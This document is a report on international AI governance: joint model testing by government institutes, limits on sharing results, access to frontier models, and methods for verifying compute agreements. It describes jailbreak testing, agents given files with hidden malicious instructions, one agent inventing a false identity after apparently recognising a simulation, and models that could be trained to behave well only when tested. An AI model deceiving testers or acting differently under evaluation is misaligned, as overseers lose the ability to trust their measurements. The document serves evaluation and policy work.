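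The plan looks modest but useful compared with the summit declarations. The two governments would use the incident channel to tell each other about particular accidents, which none of the declarations obliges a government to do. The Soviet and American navies achieved more through routine annual meetings than they could have by declaring that they wanted peace at sea.

Private talks are much less suitable for rules about military AI than for alerts. An alert needs only one informed reader, but thousands of officers have to know and apply a rule about which decisions humans must make. Other armies also need to know the rule to copy it. The Shenzhen understanding meets neither need, because outsiders have only a minister's recollection of it, in three versions. It may restrain some people, but if either army ignored it, nobody could cite the wording that army had violated.

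Countries outside the arrangement have a further complaint. Australia has no place in the channel, even though it is an American ally and its government's computers were the ones an American agent entered. The naval precedent offers some hope. Britain, West Germany, France and others later signed agreements with Moscow modelled on the 1972 one, and in 2014 more than twenty Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a common code for unplanned encounters at sea. If Washington and Beijing published their definition of an AI incident and the form of a notice, other governments could use both without either country having to reveal anything about its models.

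## Joint model testing by government AI institutes

Governments cannot warn each other about a dangerous model or agree on limits for it unless somebody has measured what it can do. Britain opened the first government institute for this work, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in ten other countries.

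An institute's testers give a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and grade what it does. They also try to jailbreak it, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. They may also measure whether volunteers get further with a dangerous task using the model than using only a search engine. These tests are most useful before release, when the developer can still fix what the testers find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on the companies' goodwill.

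### How "safety" dropped out of the names

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments said they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. In November 2024, they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, although both endorsed the Bletchley declaration.

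Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), said in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which it runs with the interior ministry, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

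The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, a critical response from the AI Now Institute, a research group, cites the UK institute's work with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to military and intelligence uses of frontier AI.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported Lutnick's complaint that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Yet the centre kept its security work. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and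 foreign influence through adversaries' AI among its priorities. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

Both governments therefore kept the tests that matter most to their security agencies. This probably helps the institutes keep their budgets and gain access to secret expertise. It also makes more of their findings hard to share.

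In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's AI minister said the network's mission was to build trust, while NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Members can hold both views while they discuss how to grade a test, but would find it harder if they had to decide which countries should see the results.

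### Three joint exercises

The network has published three joint tests.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Not named |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Agents facing fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
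| Published scores | By country | By language, without saying which of the two models earned them | By language, with letters in place of the models' names |

The first exercise was a rehearsal with old, easy tests. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), three teams gave Meta's Llama model the same mathematics problems. Singapore scored it at 89.9 per cent and the United States at 96.4, although both had shown it the same worked examples. The teams then exchanged code and records and found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software read the answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

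The American team scored the model at 82.7 on reading comprehension, and the British team scored it at 73.3. Neither team had made a mistake, but the Americans had spent more time on their instructions to the model, so their score was closer to the best the model could do. If a treaty set a limit of 80 on such a test, two honest governments could disagree about whether the same model had crossed it.

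The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The two models gave acceptable answers 85.1 and 73.7 per cent of the time on average. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking.

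People also checked an AI model's grades for the answers and disagreed with 18.9 per cent of the Japanese grades and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. They disagreed most often when the tested model had given a warning but then helped anyway, and the AI grader had accepted the warning. Local knowledge also mattered in judging the prompts. The Canadian team found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada, where the poem is out of copyright.

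Britain led a separate strand, which tested Mistral Large's hacking ability with a public set of challenges and one that France had developed internally. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating the results as a judgement on whether any model is safe to release.

By July 2025, when the members met in Vancouver, they had moved on to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how members gave two models simulated tools and set them tasks such as stealing data, or reading a file that contained a hidden malicious instruction. One model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of cases and the other in about 23 per cent. Those averages are rough, because there were only 156 tasks per language and some failures came from faulty tools.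 A few agents also seemed to realise that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU varied the models' settings and found that most changes made little difference. Repeating the tests mattered more, as one model solved 45 of a set of 79 challenges on some attempts but failed them on others. A government that had tried each challenge only once could easily have misjudged the model. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the EU's AI Office as one of the three members that ran these tests. The United States is not on the list of participants, though the testers used software that the US centre had written.

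In July 2026 the members turned some of these lessons into *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators. The guide covers only tests that software can grade and leaves out jailbreaking, agents and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. A government would most want those tests before deciding whether a model was too dangerous. Members plan to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

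### Where sharing stops

Institutes can easily share results on openly available models and public questions, because anybody could repeat the test. Deciding what to do with a result that would help an attacker is harder. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* shows that in February 2026 the members still listed what to share as an open question.

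Canada's institute has given the clearest official guidance on what testers should share. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default but distinguishes between the public, "trusted actors" such as governments, and developers. It advises testers not to publish questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or about cyberattacks, if the questions and answers contain real instructions. Testers can instead publish how they wrote and checked the questions. They should also keep successful jailbreaks from the public but may send them securely to the developer or to members of the network. They should hold back part of any test, because a developer might otherwise train its next model on the answers.

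| Kind of result | Who normally receives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on public tests | Anyone | The network's exercises |
| A general finding about a dangerous ability | Anyone, without the questions | Britain's comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills |
| A working jailbreak | The developer, and perhaps trusted governments | Weaknesses found before release |
| Questions about making weapons | Vetted people who need them | Chemical and biological test sets |
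| Tests that use state secrets | Officials with clearance and perhaps a few of the developer's staff | American nuclear tests |

In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration began testing an Anthropic model in a top-secret environment to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. The public knows that the tests took place, but not what the questions or detailed results were. Allied officials without the right clearance would know little more.

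The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, proposes a similar system for companies. Biological results would be public, restricted to trusted experts, or private, and would move to a wider group only when there was high confidence that this would do no harm. That is sensible for instructions for causing biological harm, but it also lets a company keep an embarrassing result private by calling it hazardous.

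Allies can share more in pairs than in a network of ten. The British and American institutes jointly tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024, while the full network tested a model that anyone could download. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that both institutes benefit from sharing some kinds of information with the network, withholding others and deciding the rest case by case. The British government promised in a parliamentary debate that its institute's research would be "shared with our allies" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), wording that lets it choose which research to share and with which allies.

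### Access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. The first recipients were 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The group later grew to about 200, including the US government, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

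European governments had much less success. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies Politico asked, only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model. The European Commission complained that it had tried and failed for weeks to get access, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI offered the Commission's AI Office one of its own cyber models. This helped, but European officials could not use it to learn what Mythos would do to the software in their hospitals and power stations.

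Anthropic had a reasonable case for keeping the list of users short, since each extra user increased the risk that the model or its discoveries would leak. But a private company was deciding which governments could examine a threat to their own networks. The EU can demand access to some general-purpose models under its AI Act, but this power is of limited use when a company has not put the model on the European market.

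On 12 June Anthropic disabled two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Some early users of the older preview, including Cisco, kept their access. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited but could not get access because the order came first.

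The administration wanted Anthropic to fix a reported weakness before the order would be lifted, and Anthropic objected publicly. UC Today's *Why the US Restricted Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reported that the Commission and Canada raised concerns. G7 leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models, according to a Reuters report relayed by VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Anthropic has since publicly released a successor to Fable 5, but the June order showed that allies could lose access to an American model overnight. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) notes that Europe has limited capacity to train or run models independently.

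Britain's special position also looks less secure. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the British institute would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States had written its own voluntary framework for testing models' hacking skills. Neither country has a general right to test a model before release, but the United States can threaten export controls.

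In October Britain and Canada agreed to share more information about frontier risks and to explore coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They can pool skills and staff, but the companies whose models they most want to examine are based in the United States, so the agreement's value depends partly on decisions by those companies and the US government.

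### The International AI Safety Report

Governments without access to unreleased models can still read the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and possible safeguards. The governments at Bletchley asked for it, Britain commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

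Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). These advisers help set the report's scope and review its drafts, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. They give technical comments, and the experts who write the report decide how to respond. A government therefore cannot remove a finding it dislikes, though it might be able to do so in an IPCC summary.

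The United States backed the report's first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia backed both, so the report's backers are a much broader group than the testing network. Backing the report means taking part in its advisory panel, and does not commit a government to the report's conclusions or to any policy.

The International AI Safety Report uses evidence that readers can look up. This makes it useful to governments that do not trust each other, because a Chinese official can check a claim without relying on a British institute's word. But it also means the report is likely to be weakest on hacking and biological weapons, where developers and governments keep some of the best evidence secret. The secretariat is part of the AI Security Institute, so its staff may work alongside people who have seen results that the report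 cannot cite. Publication also takes time, and the second edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, too early to cover it.

### Whether a small group is worth its exclusions

Supporters of small technical groups can point to the first exercise, in which Singapore and the United States got different results, exchanged code and found out why within weeks. It is hard to imagine 193 delegations doing that, or a government admitting the error so readily in a public debate. The members also learned from the exercise, and by February 2025 they had agreed in advance on methods for the hacking tests, which saved time afterwards.

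The network has also survived a change of government in Washington, although the new administration rejects global governance of AI. In February 2026, the day after the United States voted against the UN's Scientific Panel, NIST published the points about testing that the network's ten members agreed on, and said it would keep taking part.

Joint testing has built some trust among members, but its scope is narrow. They have mostly exchanged information about models that others could already obtain, and the test questions were largely public. Outsiders cannot tell whether members would share an alarming result about an unreleased American model, and the events of 2026 suggest that members might not get to decide.

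Most countries are also outside the network. Kenya is the only African member, and Latin America has none. This matters for the quality of the tests as well as for fairness. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, and native speakers repeatedly caught errors that the automatic graders had missed. Countries outside the network could write tasks and check grading in hundreds of other languages without learning anything secret.

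Countries without access to restricted models may also have little time to prepare. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hack about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a country that cannot examine a restricted model in April may face criminals with a similarly capable one by the end of the year.

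The public also learns less than it could. In the second exercise, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category. The network named both models but did not say which results belonged to which. It had reasons to withhold this, since its aim was to improve methods and it had run most tests only once. But both models were already available to anyone, so withholding it protected no state secret, and a Kenyan clinic choosing between them could not tell which had the weaker safeguards.

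## Proposals for checking AI agreements without exposing secrets

Government institutes have mostly run their joint tests on models that anyone could already obtain. An agreement between rival states would also have to cover models that only their developers have seen, possibly including military ones. Researchers have studied whether a state could prove it was complying without revealing its models, data or military uses. They think a state could eventually come close to doing this, but nobody has tried their methods on an agreement between hostile governments.

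One sample rule is enough to compare the methods. Suppose states agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations by chips) until the model has gone through agreed safety tests. A developer could train up to that point, save the model, have it tested and then resume training. The threshold is invented, and those in real proposals vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals including one that would start monitoring at 10²² operations and two that would require licences from 10²⁵.

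Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide an inspector's task into four parts. For the sample rule, the inspector would have to establish that:

- every declared training run happened as the developer described it;
- each declared run above the threshold stopped for the tests;
- no undeclared run took place in the known data centres;
- no hidden data centre is large enough to break the rule.

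A cheat will attack whichever part is weakest, so an excellent method for one of them is worth little if another has a gap.

Almost all the proposals focus on chips. A spy can carry away a model or a training method on a small disk, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a building and power supply big enough for them.

| Method | What goes in | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | Readiness in 2026 |
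|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Production and sales records, satellite images | Who owns how many chips, and roughly where | What the chips do | Partly usable now |
| Records from the hardware | Readings from chips, cables and power meters | Which jobs ran, in coded form | Models, data and users' messages | Designs and early products |
| Re-running samples | Parts of a training log | Whether the log is true | The model and data, if the checking computer is sealed | Research |
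| Neutral facility | One side's model, the other side's tests | The test result | The model and the test questions | Nobody has built one |
| Inspection under agreed limits | Access to a building | What equipment is there and how it connects | Documents, screens and unrelated rooms | Usable now |
| Intelligence gathering | Satellites, intercepted messages, informants | Signs of undeclared work | Whatever the other state manages to protect | In use |

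### Counting chips and data centres

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later visit a random sample to check that the chips are where their owners say. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today, partly because states could halt production at any factory they could not track.

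Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has located only 15 per cent of the chips in particular buildings, though it searched only for large buildings. Further work could trace many of the rest, but about a million chips might still have no known owner.

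A satellite can usually find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment much like a supermarket's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

Whether small sites matter depends on the threshold. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 1,000 H100 chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but only about ten months to reach 10²⁵. Satellites would probably miss a site that small, and a government could link several of them for one run. Large sites that a government deliberately hides are more worrying. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in a month.

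### Records from the hardware

An inspector can count chips to see who is able to break the rule, but needs records of what the chips did to tell whether anyone has. Those records contain the secrets that developers most want to keep, so most proposals use a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a training record and, if it later has to produce the record, prove that it is the original.

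The chips themselves could supply these fingerprints. A chip could refuse to start without approved software, which would then sign a record of every job. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced some of the necessary features, but Baker and colleagues expect attackers to get past them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component certified to a high standard.

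Equipment outside the chips avoids some of these weaknesses. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, describes how such equipment could work. A glass splitter in an optical cable sends a copy of everything that enters or leaves a group of servers to a simple device called a network tap. The tap calculates fingerprints of this data and sends only those to the inspector, while the developer keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the developer has to send the matching data to a sealed room in its own data centre, where computers work out what the job was. If the data is missing or does not match, the developer fails the check.

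*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire between the servers and the outside world, because a cheat could send traffic through any untapped cable. Inspectors could also measure the chips' power use. If the chips draw more power than their declared work needs, or that work takes suspiciously long, they are probably doing undeclared work too.

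Secure network taps are still at an early stage. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions about the taps' optics and about how to make enough of them, and calls for pilot projects.

### Re-running samples of a training log

A fingerprint proves that a record has not changed since the developer took the fingerprint, but the developer could have invented the record. Yonadav Shavit proposed a remedy in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and many later proposals include a version of it.

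During training, the developer saves the model's state at intervals, along with the data and code used between saves, and gives the inspector fingerprints of these files. The inspector picks a few intervals at random. For each one, a computer that the inspector trusts loads the starting state, repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the recorded end state. The two need not be identical, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

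The inspector can then add up the operations in the log and see when the run reached the threshold. The model saved at that point must have the same fingerprint as the one that went through the safety tests. A developer might present one long run as several short ones. The inspector could detect this because the second "run" would start from a trained model, whereas a new run starts from random numbers that the inspector can regenerate.

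Inspectors can keep the work manageable by re-running a random sample of intervals. If a developer has falsified one interval in every 100, and re-running always exposes a false one, an inspector who checks 100 intervals has a 63 per cent chance of catching the developer. Checking 300 raises the chance to 95 per cent. Real checks would be less reliable, because a developer might forge a log that reproduces correctly. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries as unfinished research. Re-running also cannot expose a run that the developer never logged.

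A complete pause in training would be easier to check. Inspectors could just confirm that chips were running permitted, finished models, as Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*. The sample rule lets training continue, so it needs the more demanding check.

### A neutral facility

The inspector's computer needs access to the model and the data to repeat the training. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting that computer in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. The developer would send in encrypted logs and models, the inspector would send in tests, and only a short agreed result, such as "passed", would come out.

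The same building could host the safety tests without showing the developer the questions or the inspector the model. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and operate the computers while the developer controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and checks what people carry out. A spy could still bribe a guard, and the building's security could not stop a developer from training its model to behave well whenever it recognised a test.

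Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a small part of this idea in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. They ran confidential safety tests using security features built into chips. The pilot is encouraging, but it involved a friendly government and a willing company, which did not have to defend it against a rival's intelligence service.

### Inspection under agreed limits

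Inspectors would still have to visit data centres to count chips and look for extra cables. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a model. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site on the other's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, but rules known as managed access allow it to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

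The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors do not learn a company's recipe from a sample. If the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

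In a data centre, the host could cover screens and labels while inspectors picked racks at random, counted the chips and traced the cables. This might help most at a military site. If inspectors found only 1,000 H100s and no fast link to other sites, they would know that the building could not break the sample rule for years, without needing to ask what the chips were used for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also advise building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors have no reason to go near the installations.

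A cheating state could move equipment before inspectors arrived, or claim that every room they wanted to see was sensitive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but warns that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for challenge inspections, but no state had requested one by 2025.

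Negotiators would also have to agree on the number of inspections. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. The treaty that states signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

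### Intelligence and whistleblowers

States would keep spying on each other under any agreement. Satellites, intercepted messages and informants are especially important for finding hidden sites, because a government that hides a site will not invite inspectors or install taps there. There is no agreed limit on which secrets spying may expose, but states already face that risk.

Baker and colleagues would add interviews with staff and protected channels for employees to report violations. Large projects are hard to keep secret because many people know about them. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could use a small, closely watched team, and fewer people will know about a violation as AI takes over more of the engineering. These methods are among the quickest to set up, but Baker and colleagues cannot say how reliable they would be.

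### Equipment that neither side trusts

Whenever a method uses a sealed device, the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to report compliance, and the host fears that it secretly records the data it checks. Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on this problem for three decades. They want to let an inspector confirm that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design, which a full measurement of its radiation would do.

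The usual way to check an object without exposing secrets is an information barrier. A detector measures the object, a sealed computer compares the readings with agreed criteria, and a green or red light comes on. This works only if both sides trust the computer. According to Cankaya, researchers have never managed to build an electronic system that both could trust, apart from extremely simple chips.

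In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to check that a nuclear warhead is real without a trusted computer. The host secretly loads a set of detectors with the reverse of the pattern a real warhead would produce. Neutrons pass through the object being inspected and into the detectors. If the object is genuine, the two patterns add up to a uniform reading that reveals nothing about the design, while a fake produces a visibly uneven one. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use on the object and which on a warhead already known to be real, so the host cannot prepare a set to suit a fake. Researchers have since tested the idea on metal cubes, but no arms control treaty has used it.

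Cankaya concludes that rivals should each bring their own computer to the sealed room rather than try to build a chip that both trust. Both computers would receive the same data and run the same check, and a result would leave the room only if their results matched. The two sides would then need to jointly inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters. A small leak would remain, because a computer could send its owner a signal by deliberately disagreeing. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

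Parties to an agreement would also need a procedure for honest faults. A mismatch during a check could result from cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving gradually to closer inspection, a temporary pause at the data centre and partial penalties.

### What better methods do to the trade-off

These methods could change the result of the earlier illustration, in which cheating gained a state *G* = 5, getting caught cost it *L* = 10 and the agreement was worth *V* = 4. Deterrence needed a transparency *t* of 0.50, but the state would accept no more than 0.45, so the talks failed. Suppose a new method doubles the chance of detection for the same exposure. The chance is now 2*t*, and inspection deters cheating if

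2*tL* ≥ *G*.

The lowest *t* that deters cheating falls to 0.25, well below the ceiling, so agreement becomes possible. At that level the state loses 1.25 from exposure, compared with 5 before. Even a method that raised detection by about 12 per cent would be enough in this example.

The improvement would be smaller if better analysis also exposed more secrets. Daley, who considers an agreement very similar to the sample rule, warns that AI can help inspectors detect violations and also infer unrelated things from the same data. If the new method doubled what inspectors learned about everything else, the harm from exposure would be 20(2*t*)². The ceiling would fall to 0.22, and the talks would fail again.

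Another limit is that taps and sealed rooms improve detection only where inspectors have installed them, which excludes hidden sites. If the chance of finding a hidden site is 0.30, a cheat who uses one expects to lose 3 and gain 5, however good the checks are elsewhere.

Daley also points out that a state that expects its lead to give it a lasting monopoly would have little reason to join. In this example, even certain detection would not deter a state that valued a secret run at 20.

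### Time and cost

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Equipment outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware. They expect verification of detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years.

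The costs are more uncertain. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips with flawed security features, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped roughly four million data-centre chips in 2023, and the world now has about five times as many frontier AI chips. Cankaya wants outside equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, or less than $12 billion for the same four million chips. Cankaya also wants it to take only weeks or months to deploy, but nobody has built such a system.

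The researchers broadly agree that verification is achievable with enough work. But the two main studies of 2025 share an author, Miles Brundage, and some people in this small field are developing the tools they assess. This makes an additional study by Chinese and Western researchers useful. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the methods vary in maturity and called for more testing with governments and companies.

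*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a crude last resort for states that need an agreement before verification tools are ready. They could switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would expose few secrets, but it would also stop the chips' ordinary commercial work, so governments would accept it only if they were very frightened.

### More efficient algorithms and older models

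Developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capabilities with less computing power. A computing threshold that covers dangerous models in 2027 might miss them in 2030, so states would have to lower it, and each reduction would extend monitoring to smaller sites that are harder to find. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely, but they think governments can use it to monitor the most capable models while preparing defences against their capabilities. States could gain more time by limiting chip production or research into efficiency, but at a high cost.

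The sample rule also does not cover the original training of models finished before it took effect. A government could hide a copy of one of these models and make it more dangerous with a training run far below the threshold. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare therefore sets a separate limit for further training, at a tenth of its limit for new models.

Inspectors could still monitor large-scale use of older models, which takes thousands of chips, but a small team of hackers needs far fewer. Baker and colleagues think that chip records and network taps might eventually show that a model had never left its monitored chips, but that would not help with a copy made before the monitoring started.

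### Reviewers who publish only a judgement

A sealed computer can report that a developer ran the required tests in time, but it is much worse at judging whether the tests were good or whether the developer drew sensible conclusions from them. A person has to read the evidence to judge those things. The developer can limit who sees the evidence by letting an outside reviewer read it in confidence and publish only a judgement.

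METR did this on a small scale in October 2026, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

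Some confidential examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned of this judgement without seeing the examples. A foreign government could use such a warning to ask for further tests, and the company would have revealed very little.

METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, so a reassuring judgement deserves less weight than a critical one. Rival governments would also doubt a single reviewer's impartiality, so a joint team might do better if reviewers from both countries had to agree on every published sentence. Unlike a computer, whose memory can be wiped, the team's members would still remember what they had seen. States would therefore probably let such a team see test results long before model designs or military uses.
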